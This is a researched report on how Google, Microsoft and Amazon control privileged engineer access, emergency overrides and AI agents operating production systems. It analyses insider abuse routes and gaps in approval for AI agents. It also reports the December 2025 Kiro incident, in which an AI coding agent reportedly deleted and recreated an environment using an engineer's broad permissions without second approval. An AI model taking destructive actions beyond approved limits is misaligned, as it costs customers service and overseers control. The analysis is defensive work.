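| Emergency shell with approval | An SRE with a justification and an authorised colleague's approval | Narrow tools and proxies | A full transcript of the session | The approver, beforehand |
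| Unilateral operation | An engineer already entitled to change that system | The second person | The justification and the use | Security staff or a cross-team audit group |
| BAB override | An engineer deploying a job | Code review and build checks | The justification, details of the job and a snapshot of the code | Central security and the service's owners |
| Lockout keys | Google doesn't say | All the usual limits on shell access, including approval | A full transcript of the session | Google doesn't say |

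An emergency shell lets Mara bypass the limits of her tools, but she still needs Jonas's approval. Google likewise requires approval even for emergency access to the services most critical to its security. Access on demand also requires approval.

The unilateral operation lets an engineer act alone when the approval system has failed. In their 2019 talk, Czapiński and Wolafka suggested that the engineer first contact the SREs who run the approval service. If that doesn't work, she can request the operation and give a reason, and the request "should likely alert security people". They also planned for failures of the safe proxy. If something the proxy depends on is down, the proxy's SREs can switch it to an emergency mode, in which it might store audit logs locally. If the proxy itself is down, the engineer requests temporary membership of the production group, which gives her much broader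 powers than the proxy did.

BAB's override is a flag that lets a job run even if nobody has reviewed its code or built it verifiably. Mara would need it for a new fix that can't wait for review, or if BAB itself were broken. She wouldn't need it to return to last week's version of the file store, which should pass the ordinary check. But the flag would also let her copying program start with filestore-prod's credentials and read the merger agreement. Google mentions the justification, the log and the notifications for the override, but no second approval.

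Google keeps SSH "lockout keys" for when its staff can't get into its machines by any normal means. It generates the keys through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. They are Google's only stated exception to its ban on unilateral shell access.

If Mara can invoke one of these routes alone, she has unilateral access in the sense defined at the start, even if using it sets off an alarm. Beekley and Bird could say that nobody on their team had *standing* unilateral access, but the team had an emergency process for when approval was unavailable. They listed conditions that "should" be true before anyone uses it, but the talk doesn't make clear whether software enforces them. If it does, a malicious engineer has to disable the approval service first. If the conditions are only a policy, she can use the process while approval is still available and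 lie about the reason.

### Facebook's engineers lose their way in

The need for an emergency route is clearest when a company's normal routes all fail at once. On 4 October 2021, Facebook (now Meta) disappeared from the internet for about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Facebook (2021) published its own account the next day.

During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command meant to measure the spare capacity of Facebook's backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. Facebook had a tool to block dangerous commands, much like the safety checks in zero-touch production, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

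The smaller facilities that direct users to Facebook's servers then lost contact with the data centres. They are designed to withdraw from the internet when this happens, because losing contact usually means their own connection is faulty. Once they had all withdrawn, computers could no longer find Facebook through the internet's address system. Many internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate also stopped working.

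Facebook also had an out-of-band network, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main one fails. That was down as well, so the company sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and the routers were designed to be hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures before they could work on the machines.

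Facebook concluded that better security every day was worth slower recovery from a rare event. That judgement is hard to check because the account doesn't include how many of the six hours were due to the protections. It is easy to agree with if they added 20 minutes, but if they added four hours, a cloud provider's customers might disagree, especially a hospital that couldn't open its patients' records during the outage.

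The failure of the out-of-band network seems more instructive than the locked doors, because an emergency route is of little use if it fails along with the normal one. An approval system's emergency bypass has the same weakness if it needs the company's usual login service, as do keys meant for a lockout if they are stored on a server that nobody can reach. Keeping the keys offline avoids this, although somebody still has to fetch them.

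### Making the exception hard to abuse

A provider can keep an emergency route available but limit who can use it and from where. Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting it to very few people, generally the SRE team responsible for keeping the system running. They also suggest that the route around zero trust networking should work only from *panic rooms*, which are specific locations with extra physical security. A thief in another country with Mara's login would then also have to get into the room. They acknowledge the irony of having zero trust networking fall back on trusting a location.

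Those protections limit who can break the glass, and Google uses two kinds of review to judge afterward whether they should have. A team might go through the past week's emergency uses at its regular meeting. Mara's teammates know the file store well enough to notice if she keeps opening something she doesn't need, and having to explain herself to them gives her a reason to use the ordinary tools. A central security team knows less about the file store but can compare events across the company. It may spot a worrying pattern when five teams each have one odd login that looks harmless on its own. The central team can also set tripwires, which are extra alerts that few other people know about. BAB's override notifies both teams, so Mara couldn't hide an override just by being the person who reads her own team's alerts.

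Engineers also need to practise using emergency routes. Beekley and Bird said their team used its process periodically because people get bad at procedures they rarely follow. Facebook's experience supports this. It had long run "storm" drills, in which it deliberately took a service, data centre or whole region offline. These drills helped engineers bring everything back without overloading the power supply or crashing the servers again. But Facebook had never practised losing the whole backbone, the failure that locked its engineers out.

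Drills make the log harder to interpret, since a thief's session might be mistaken for a drill. A provider can reduce this risk by scheduling drills in advance and using test data. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how often teams use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, which would show whether a team had started using them as a shortcut.

### Why a shell transcript proves less than a log of commands

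Reviewers can judge an engineer's actions only from what was logged. When the engineer used a narrow tool, the log shows what they did with it, and reviewers can also rule out anything the tool has no command for. For example, if the tool only installs settings files, the engineer can't have used it to read a customer's files.

Reviewers learn almost nothing from a record that an engineer opened a shell. A full transcript is better, but it records what appeared on the screen, which can differ from what happened on the machine. The engineer could run a program called check-disk that also copies a merger agreement and prints only "disk OK". A reviewer would need the program itself to find the theft, and the engineer might have deleted it. According to Barrett and colleagues, if a program draws menus on the screen, people can follow the transcript only by replaying it.

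Where the log is stored also matters, because Mara may be able to edit it if it is on the same machine as her emergency shell. Sending the log to another machine immediately is safer, but may be impossible if the network is down. The proxy's emergency mode stores its logs locally, which leaves some risk of tampering but lets it work during an outage.

### What happened when hospitals allowed overrides

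Cloud providers publish almost no figures on emergency access, but hospitals have measured a similar practice for 20 years. Many electronic record systems let staff override the normal restrictions if they give a reason. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of one such system and found that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was also too large, and the reasons in it too uninformative, to audit for misuse.

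*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, gives figures from Røstad's research at eight hospitals. In one month, staff used the general override 54,096 times, or 17% of all the times they looked at a record. They used a separate emergency function only 67 times. The general override was for legitimate work that the permission rules had failed to anticipate, such as when a patient moved between departments. Staff used it routinely because the ordinary rules fitted the work badly, not because they were inventing emergencies.

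Staff who were asked for reasons didn't always give useful ones. At another Norwegian hospital, according to Hystad, a third of those who used the override most often didn't consciously choose a reason from the list. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues (2015), in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record*, studied a hospital in Buenos Aires where staff had to justify 15% of 20.5 million accesses. About a million of the justifications were free text, and 52% of those were nonsense or acronyms with no clear meaning. The researchers thought many users had also learned to pick "patient under my care" because it took only two clicks.

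Review doesn't necessarily work better when overrides are rare, since many of them may still be mistakes. Australia's national system, My Health Record, has an emergency function for overriding restrictions that a patient has set. Staff used it 205 times in March 2019, up from 80 the previous July, according to Government News. That was only 0.1% of accesses. *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019) reports that, according to the official audit, only 8.2% of the 205, or about 17, involved a record with any restrictions to override. Many of the other users may have misunderstood the function.

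The agency in charge asked for a written explanation of every emergency access, and some healthcare providers never replied. The Australian National Audit Office (2019) concluded that the agency couldn't be sure that every access had respected privacy. The review failed even though the number of cases was manageable, because nobody made the providers answer.

The problem persisted as emergency accesses to Australia's My Health Record system grew to 6,557 in 2022. The country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies that had used emergency access that year. Its *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* (2024) reports that 145 of the 222 that answered the relevant question (65%) said they hadn't used it. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs.

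Hystad, drawing on Røstad, explains that most safety-critical systems refuse access when authorization is uncertain, while hospital systems allow it because a doctor may need an unconscious patient's record within minutes. A cloud provider should be able to do much better than a hospital at limiting emergency access, since its engineers can usually restart a program or move traffic without reading anyone's files. Google can also put a second engineer on call and improve its tools after each emergency.

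But a doctor's override typically opens one patient's record, while an emergency shell on a storage service might expose thousands of customers, so it takes far fewer misuses at a provider than at a hospital to do the same damage. The Norwegian result could also easily recur in production. If Mara's tools can't do her normal work, she will use the emergency route every week, and her reviewers will stop being surprised when she does.

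### When an audit comes too late

The most common defence of break-glass is that the provider audits every use. This does deter some insiders. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (2022) reports that, in a trial at a US medical centre, an email warning after an employee's first unauthorised look at patient data was 95% effective in preventing another. The trial wasn't randomised, and staff who look up a neighbour out of curiosity are probably easier to discourage than someone paid by a competitor. It also measured repeat offences, so the employees had already seen patient data once before the hospital warned them.

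Audits can catch only what reviewers look at. Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that one US hospital system logged over four million record accesses in a week. The researchers used software to look for an innocent explanation of each access, such as an appointment, so that people could concentrate on the rest. Their method could explain over 94% of accesses, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026). If the same share held for that week, up to 240,000 accesses would still need a closer look. Hystad reports that software in a more selective Norwegian pilot examined 7.3 million look-ups and scored 150 as especially suspicious, and that managers followed up 29. That workload is practical, but the figures don't show how many improper look-ups the software missed.

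Providers have good reason to keep emergency use rare, since that largely avoids this problem of volume, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing. If Mara stops the file store without good reason, a colleague who gets the alert can check the log to see what to restart, and customers get their service back after some delay. Even a deletion may be reversible if the provider has separate backups, as UniSuper's recovery showed. But nobody can undo the copying of a merger agreement. Alassia and colleagues make the same point about patients, who permanently lose their confidentiality after one breach.

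An immediate alert might interrupt a large theft. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours, perhaps long enough for a security team to react. At ten gigabits per second, it would take 13 minutes. Copying the merger agreement would take a fraction of a second at either speed. BAB's daily check would probably be too slow to interrupt either theft, so the notification sent when someone uses the override matters more.

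It would therefore make sense to let one engineer stop, restart or redirect a service alone in an emergency, but to require a second person before anyone reads or exports data. Narrow emergency tools can enforce that distinction, but a shell on a production machine or an override that lets any program run as filestore-prod can't, because either could be used to steal data as well as to repair the service.

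Relying on fear of the audit can also deter people from using access they need. In one Norwegian survey cited by Hystad, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would record it. An SRE who expects to be questioned after every emergency might likewise hesitate while customers wait. Requiring approval can be easier on her, since a colleague shares the decision.

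During a lockout, no approval software works, but a provider could still involve a second person by keeping the keys in a safe that takes two people to open. Google doesn't describe such an arrangement and calls the access unilateral. Two-person custody would stop a lone insider from taking the keys, but it would prolong the lockout if one of the two people couldn't get to the safe.

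## Zero standing access and zero operator access at Microsoft and Amazon

Google keeps emergency routes because its engineers sometimes need to do things that their usual tools don't allow. Amazon says it has built some of its services with no way for its staff to reach customer data, even in an emergency. Microsoft relies mainly on giving engineers no privileged access until they request it.

Under what Microsoft calls *zero standing access*, each engineer's own account has administrative powers only for a limited time, as with Google's access on demand. *Enforcing Zero Standing Access* (Kumar and Shin, 2018) contrasts this with an older practice in which administrators share a few powerful accounts and check out the passwords as needed. Those accounts keep their powers permanently, so a thief can use a stolen one at any time, and investigators have to work out who was using it.

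Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses the term *zero operator access* for services that give its staff, whom it calls operators, no technical means of reaching customer data.

Zero standing access and zero operator access both differ from zero-touch production, which governs how engineers make changes. Under zero standing access, an engineer may still change a live system by hand once she has permission. Zero operator access is mainly a promise about data, and doesn't by itself stop an operator from shutting down a customer's service by mistake.

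### One support case under each approach

Suppose the law firm also rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on hardware shared with other customers. The virtual machine freezes most nights. The firm asks the provider for help, and the case goes to Mara.

If her employer uses zero standing access, she can't look at the physical machine when the ticket arrives. She has to request access, give a reason and wait for a decision. If the request is approved, she may have enough access for the next few hours to find the fault, and perhaps to see some of the firm's data.

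If her employer uses a limited tool, as Google does, she may not need that access. She can use the tool to check how much memory the virtual machine is using or to move the machine to other hardware. She can read the firm's files with it only if it has a command for that.

At AWS, Mara would also use a limited tool, but none of its commands can return the customer's data and she has no other way in. According to AWS, nobody can log in to the physical machines that run its current virtual machines or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. The hardware and software are designed to enforce this restriction, even on the most senior operators.

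However, if the fault is too subtle for the tool, Mara can't investigate it where it occurs. AWS has to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware, and the firm's machine might keep freezing in the meantime. AWS says such cases are rare and considers the trade-off worthwhile.

### Lockbox in Microsoft 365

When Microsoft defended its digital escorts, it referred to an internal process called Lockbox. Its documentation from 2024 explains how Lockbox works for Microsoft 365, which includes the company's email and document services. According to Microsoft, every engineer who wants to connect to a Microsoft 365 system or access customer data must go through it. Lockbox grants a request only if it meets six conditions:

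- The engineer is eligible for a service team account.
- She belongs to the Lockbox role that matches the work.
- The time she wants is within the permitted maximum.
- She has a legitimate business reason.
- The system she wants to reach is within the scope of her work.
- A manager approves.

According to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, an engineer needs background screening, training and a manager's approval before she receives the account. To stay eligible, she must repeat the training every year and the screening every two years. The account gives her no administrative powers.

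Lockbox automatically rejects requests that fall outside an engineer's role or exceed its limits, which should leave approvers with fewer requests to read. The requests that reach them all look legitimate, including any from a malicious engineer who asks only for what her role allows.

When the approver is her manager, Mara can't pressure them the way a senior engineer might pressure a junior colleague. But the manager probably also wants the team to fix faults quickly, and may know less than a teammate about what a particular request would allow.

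After approval, Mara has to connect from a Secure Admin Workstation, a laptop that Microsoft has made for this purpose. It has no email, its USB ports don't work, and it runs only programs on an approved list. Microsoft maintains these laptops as a second, stricter fleet of computers, though Google's engineers doubted that a company would keep one up for long. Mara then passes through a gateway that requires a physical smart card, disconnects her after 15 minutes of inactivity, and signs her out after 24 hours.

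What she can do next depends on how she connects. With Remote PowerShell, a command-line tool, she can run only the commands included in her approved level of access. In Microsoft's example from its email service, she might have Get-Mailbox, which displays a mailbox's settings, but not Set-Mailbox, which changes them. This approach is similar to Google's narrow APIs. With Remote Desktop, she gets a session on a server, but Microsoft restricts the programs and commands she can run there.

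Lockbox approval is therefore broader than approving one command but narrower than approving a whole role. Microsoft says the access is for "the specific action requested", but a manager who approves a session doesn't see each command in advance. In its guidance on operator access, Microsoft acknowledges that how much data an approved engineer can reach depends on the service and how the customer has set it up.

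### Azure's just-in-time access

Azure is Microsoft's platform for renting computing power and storage, and its rules for approval are less uniform. If the law firm's virtual machine ran on Azure, the case would proceed like this, according to Microsoft:

1. The firm opens a support ticket, and a support engineer takes it.
2. The engineer tries to solve the problem with standard tools and with data that the service generates about itself.
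3. If that fails, the engineer asks a just-in-time access service for greater permissions. If the case has moved to the team that runs the product, an engineer there may make the request instead.
4. The access service evaluates the request. It considers which resources the request covers, what level of permission it seeks, and whether the requester is using multi-factor login or an account isolated from everyday work.
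5. Depending on the rule that applies, someone inside Microsoft may also have to approve, such as the head of customer support or the manager of the product team.

If a Microsoft engineer needs direct access to a customer's data, and the customer has turned on Customer Lockbox, the customer must normally approve the access as well.

The fifth step matters most here. Microsoft says a request "might" include internal approval. If the rule doesn't require that approval and the firm isn't asked for its own, software alone approves the request, and Mara has unilateral access until the grant expires. This would still count as zero standing access, because she had no privileges before she asked.

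In 2018, Kumar and Shin described a stricter practice inside Microsoft, in which all such requests "require approvals". Microsoft may have changed its rules since, or the paper may describe the general principle and the Azure documentation the exceptions. "Approvals" could also include approval by software. Kumar and Shin also describe an access product for Office 365 customers, which Microsoft modelled on its own practice, and it lets administrators have some requests approved automatically.

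Automatic approval is reasonable for harmless requests, such as reading a machine's error counts, but the Azure documentation doesn't specify whether it can also give engineers access to customer data.

### Figures from the Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft publishes progress reports on its Secure Future Initiative (SFI), a company-wide security programme. Some of the work addresses weaknesses that Microsoft suspects Storm-0558 exploited. The programme covers much more than staff access, so its overall scores are a poor measure of progress on access approval. The *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) rated 5 of 28 objectives as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) rated 3 objectives as having reached their target, 3 as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress.

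The more specific figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), published that April, its successor Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, and Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*, which summarises the position in November 2025:

| Measure | Progress | Effect on a malicious engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Login that resists phishing | 99.97% of user and device pairs (July 2026) | Little, since she uses her own login |
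| Locked-down devices | Required for all production access (November 2025) | Makes it harder to carry data away |
| Proof that a person is present when code changes | 81% of production code branches (April 2025); nearly all production code changes (November 2025) | Little, since she can confirm her own change |
| Minimum number of approvers for code | Repositories enforce it; no percentage (November 2025) | She needs a colleague to approve her code |
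| Permanent administrative access to engineering systems | "Reduced"; no percentage (November 2025) | She has to request access |
| Removal of high privileges | 78% complete (November 2025) | Indirect, since this concerns applications |

Microsoft (2025) uses "high-privileged access" for cases in which an application or service gets broad access to customers' content, so the last figure doesn't mean that 78% of engineers have lost their powerful access. Reducing this access still helps, because anyone who takes control of such an application can use its permissions, just as Mara could use those of filestore-prod.

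Most of the percentages measure protection against outsiders who steal a login. Storm-0558 showed why that protection is valuable, but an employee acting under her own name already has a valid login and an approved laptop. The share of production access requests that a second person reviews would be the most important figure for her case. Microsoft's July 2026 announcement includes no figure for that or for just-in-time access.

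### Amazon's controls on its operators

Amazon's public account is shorter and puts more weight on removing access altogether. AWS names five services among those with zero operator access:

- its Key Management Service
- its virtual machines, called EC2
- Lambda, which runs short programs on request
- its managed Kubernetes service
- Wickr, a messaging service

The list doesn't include Amazon S3, the storage service where a law firm would be most likely to keep its files, though the list isn't exhaustive. AWS also says that it adds "an additional layer of control" when staff need to reach internal resources that may hold customer data, which implies that such resources exist.

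For operations that people do perform, AWS gives operators credentials that expire after a short time, so a stolen one is useful only briefly. Operators work through interfaces that allow only limited operations and require several people to approve sensitive ones. AWS doesn't define "sensitive" or say how many people must approve.

AWS also lists "contingent authorization mechanisms" among its defences without explaining the term. It presumably means that a permission takes effect only if another condition is met, such as an open support case or another person's consent. The same page describes one mechanism that would fit, Forward Access Sessions. When one AWS service acts on a customer's data in another, it has to present cryptographic proof that the customer authorised the operation. But this restricts services acting for customers, and AWS doesn't say whether its operators face an equivalent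 check.

Separate teams run the systems that grant access and the systems that monitor it, a practice known as separation of duties. Software on each machine quickly sends logs to a central system that the security team operates, and an alert goes off if that software stops. AWS also says it has no shared team accounts, so each action can be traced to one person.

These records may reveal a theft only after it has happened. To prevent one, AWS depends on its limited interfaces and on the people who approve sensitive operations.

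### Two signatures for the key service

Amazon's clearest published approval rule covers the Key Management Service, which holds the keys that many customers use to encrypt their data. The service keeps these keys in hardware security modules, which are built to use keys without revealing them. AWS's *Internal communication security* explains that an operator can't change the modules' critical protections alone. Each command that changes these protections has a rule specifying one or more roles and the minimum number of people from each who must sign.

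AWS doesn't publish the actual numbers. Suppose a command needs two signatures from a role with five members, including Mara and Jonas.

1. Mara writes the command and signs it with her private key.
2. She sends it to Jonas, who signs the same command with his.
3. The security module looks up both operators' public keys and checks each signature.
4. It checks that the two signers satisfy the rule, and then runs the command.

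Jonas's signature applies only to the command he signed, so Mara can't change it afterwards. The module also checks the signatures itself, so an attacker who took over the software that passed the command between Mara and Jonas still couldn't produce a second signature. But the module only checks which keys were used, so if Mara had stolen Jonas's key, she could produce both signatures.

Suppose Mara is malicious and each of the other four operators has a 1% chance of signing a harmful command, through carelessness, collusion or a stolen key. If the rule requires two signatures, she needs one of the four, and her chance of success is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If it requires three, she needs two of the four, and her chance falls to about 0.06%.

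The same rule can hold up an honest operator. Suppose each of the other four is available at any given moment with a probability of 90%:

| Signatures required, out of five operators | Chance that a malicious operator gets enough | Chance that an honest operator can get enough at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 0.000001% | 66% |

On these numbers, a third signature adds a lot of security for little delay, while requiring all five would often leave the operators unable to proceed. The percentages are invented, though, and extra signatures add less security if the operators tend to miss the same things.

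AWS has stronger evidence that its cryptography is secure than that its operators are careful. Campagna, Cohen and colleagues used a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to show that the protocol governing the top-level keys in AWS Key Management Service is secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. This kind of proof cannot establish whether an operator reads a command before signing it.

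The quorum also doesn't apply every time someone uses a key, because its signatures protect the rules under which the security modules work. When the law firm opens an encrypted file, an AWS server sends the security module a request over an authenticated connection to decrypt the file's key, and no operator signs anything.

### Approval at one remove

Two-person approval is still useful under zero operator access. There is no operator access to approve, but engineers wrote the software that makes such access impossible, and they keep changing it.

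Kubernetes runs customers' containers, and its control plane decides where each one runs and stores the settings, which can include passwords. In Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, AWS operates the control plane. *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* states that AWS staff can't open a session on the control plane or read customer content there. Staff use administrative interfaces that permit only listed actions, such as running diagnostics. The consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed the design for AWS.

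Suppose Mara works on this service and wants the law firm's stored passwords. No existing action returns them, so she proposes a new one, labeled a diagnostic report, that includes part of the settings database. AWS says that changes to the administrative interfaces always require review and approval by more than one party, and that only tested software from a trusted pipeline can run on the control plane. A colleague therefore has to approve her change before it can run. Even then, encryption might keep her from reading the database, since AWS says its staff can't get the keys in readable form, but she could try to have the new action run where the service has already decrypted the settings.

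So "no technical means" describes the current software, and it stays true only if reviewers reject changes like Mara's. Google depends on code review in the same way with Binary Authorization for Borg.

Reviewing a new interface in advance is still better than approving access in the middle of an outage. The reviewer can take a day to run tests and consult a specialist, and he reviews the interface once instead of approving every use of it. However, a mistake is more serious. Wrongly approving a request for temporary access gives one engineer a few hours on one system, while wrongly approving a new interface might let any operator permitted to use it read the settings of every customer on the service until someone notices.

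AWS also says that no employee can deploy to the control plane except through the pipeline, but it doesn't explain in its announcement who can change the pipeline.

### The three providers compared

The providers are hard to rank because their statements cover different things. Microsoft's rule for Microsoft 365 applies to every request for access, but the session a manager approves may be fairly broad. In its strongest statements, Amazon rules out access altogether, but only for certain services. Google explains its methods in the most detail but, like the others, gives few figures on how they work in practice.

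| Provider | What triggers approval | Who approves | What the statement covers | What the provider's descriptions leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Temporary membership of a production role, riskier commands through a proxy, or an emergency shell | Another authorised person, often a teammate | No unilateral access to the services most critical to security, except in a lockout | Whether every tool that reaches customer data requires approval, and how often approvers refuse |
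| Microsoft 365 | Any request to connect to its systems or access customer data | An authorised manager | All access by service engineers | How often managers refuse, and how much a typical approval allows |
| Microsoft Azure | A request for greater permissions, if the applicable rule requires approval | For example, the head of customer support or a product team's manager | Just-in-time access by support and product engineers | Which rules require a person's approval |
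| Amazon | "Sensitive" operations, critical commands to the key service's security modules, and changes to the Kubernetes service's administrative interfaces | Several people; for the key service, operators in named roles | Operator access in general, with no access to customer data in certain services | Which operations count as sensitive, how many people must approve, and what contingent authorization means |

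## Automation and AI agents as privileged operators

When a provider removes its engineers' production access, software takes over the powers they had. Code review limits the people who write that software or edit its settings. Anyone who can switch the software off or override its safety checks needs to follow the same approval rules as an engineer with a production shell.

### An outage with no insider

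Automation can also do great damage when nobody misuses it. On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at AWS disrupted its Northern Virginia region. The outage affected apps such as Reddit, Roblox and Snapchat, according to Reuters.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so the system can survive the loss of one.

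1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

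The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand. They found the source of the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours. But the system that manages AWS's physical servers had stalled in the meantime, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. According to AWS, the event ended at 2:20 the next afternoon, about fourteen and a half hours after it began.

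A second approver could not have prevented this on the night, because nobody had made a request to refuse. The automation ran its safety check only once, at the start, and conditions changed before the software acted. The recovery also shows the risk of removing every human route into production. AWS later disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them, and is adding a limit on how much capacity some of its systems can remove at once.

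### What an AI agent counts as

The Enactor follows rules that engineers wrote. An AI agent uses a model to choose actions and tools to carry them out, so reviewing its code reveals less about what it will do.

Suppose Mara asks an agent to fix the errors in cluster B. The agent proposes restarting a job, and Mara approves. Has a second party approved the restart?

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes nearly the same case in a simulated outage. An agent picks a restart from a fixed set of standard remedies, and the on-call engineer reads the plan and approves it. Google's policy software can require two-person approval for some actions, which suggests that the engineer's approval counts as only one of the two.

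When the restart fails, the agent finds a faulty configuration change, writes a correction, and tells the engineer to review and approve it. Google's code review requires approval from someone other than the author, but the article doesn't specify whether the agent or the engineer counts as the author. If the agent does, the engineer's approval might be enough, but if the agent is only the engineer's tool, a colleague has to approve.

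There are three ways to classify the agent, and each can be tried on Mara's restart.

If the agent counts as automation, zero-touch production permits the restart as long as software checks it first, and Mara's approval is an extra safeguard. Treating the agent as automation makes sense when it responds to an alert by itself, but less sense when Mara instructs it, because she could tell it to fetch the merger agreement and then approve that request herself.

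If the agent is Mara's tool, she has both requested the restart and approved it, so Jonas still needs to approve. The drawback is that a tool normally has its user's permissions, including ones the task doesn't need.

Even if the agent is a party of its own, with its own identity and permissions, its proposal and Mara's approval would not count as the actions of two parties under SLSA's rule that nobody may "control or influence" more than one account with review privileges, because Mara told the agent what to work on.

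GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, treats its coding agent Copilot as an outside contributor, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Someone who gives Copilot a task can review the result, but GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that this person's approval doesn't count towards the number a project requires, so another reviewer has to approve it.

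Mara and her agent do not count as two people under any of the three answers. The choice matters more for what the agent can do and whose name appears in the log.

### The Kiro incident

In December 2025, Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, was involved in an interruption at AWS while working with an engineer's permissions. Kiro can take actions as well as write code. Amazon and the Financial Times, which first reported the incident in early 2026, give different accounts of the cause.

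Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire. This interrupted a system that customers used for 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to Gizmodo's summary of the newspaper's report. But the engineer involved had broader permissions than more junior staff, and Amazon treated Kiro as an extension of its operator, so Kiro had the engineer's permissions and made the change without a second approval.

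Amazon employees also told the newspaper that this was the second recent disruption to involve the company's AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted AWS about it. It called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon also told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

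The two accounts agree that there was an interruption in December, that an AI tool was involved, and that the engineer had too much access. They disagree about whether to blame the tool and whether AWS had a second event. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted or address whether Kiro chose to delete anything.

Neither account is ideal evidence, because the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon has a commercial interest in Kiro, which it sells to customers. A detailed timeline might settle the matter, but AWS promises a public summary only after events with broad and significant impact on customers. An event that affected one reporting tool in one region presumably does not qualify.

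Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But engineers often have permissions they would never think of using, and an agent trying to fix a problem may use any of them. Kiro requests authorization by default, but this wouldn't have involved a second person if the engineer running it could grant the request.

Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which implies that some production access hadn't required it before. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

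Peer review may not help if people trust what an agent tells them. In one of several recent outages at Amazon's online shop, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki, the company acknowledged in March 2026. AWS was not involved. Limits on the agent's permissions would have made no difference, because a person acted on its advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that internal documents obtained by CNBC included a promise of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

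### Separate identities and borrowed permissions

Google and Microsoft both describe giving an agent its own identity, so that it doesn't automatically inherit all of its user's permissions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google's agents must not use their developers' standing credentials, and should get only the access they need, when they need it. Separate identities also let Google reserve some actions for people and log whether a person or an agent acted.

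One of these agents, AI Operator, responds to production alerts and has handled thousands of incidents. A human SRE must approve any critical operation it proposes, but it resolves minor incidents by itself. The paper doesn't specify how Google distinguishes critical operations from minor incidents.

AI Operator can't run its fixes directly. A separate control system first does a trial run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for conflicting actions. If the risk seems unusually high, the control system sends the request to a person, even if the agent could normally act without approval. SREs have a "red button" that pauses every agent's actions at once.

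When AI Operator starts from an alert and an SRE accepts its proposal, only one person has approved. That is safer than letting the SRE type any command, because she didn't choose the action. But the SRE on call can also comment on the agent's work and redirect it at each step, so she could try to steer it towards the action she wanted and then accept it. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas expect Google to rely less on human confirmation as its confidence in the agents grows.

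Microsoft offers its equivalent, Azure SRE Agent, to customers. In March 2026 the company reported that it was also running more than 1,300 of these agents across its own services and had used them to mitigate more than 35,000 incidents.

Each agent has its own identity, but it can also use a person's permissions. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* explains that an agent without permission for an action can ask an administrator to lend theirs. In a longer investigation, the agent can then use those permissions for every operation in the task. The administrator sees one command but may be approving a whole series, much like someone who approves membership of a role.

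In an example from Microsoft, a junior engineer asks the agent to repair a faulty setting, and an administrator has to approve the plan. This involves two people, but the rule only requires the approver to be an administrator, so an administrator who asks for a repair can apparently approve it too.

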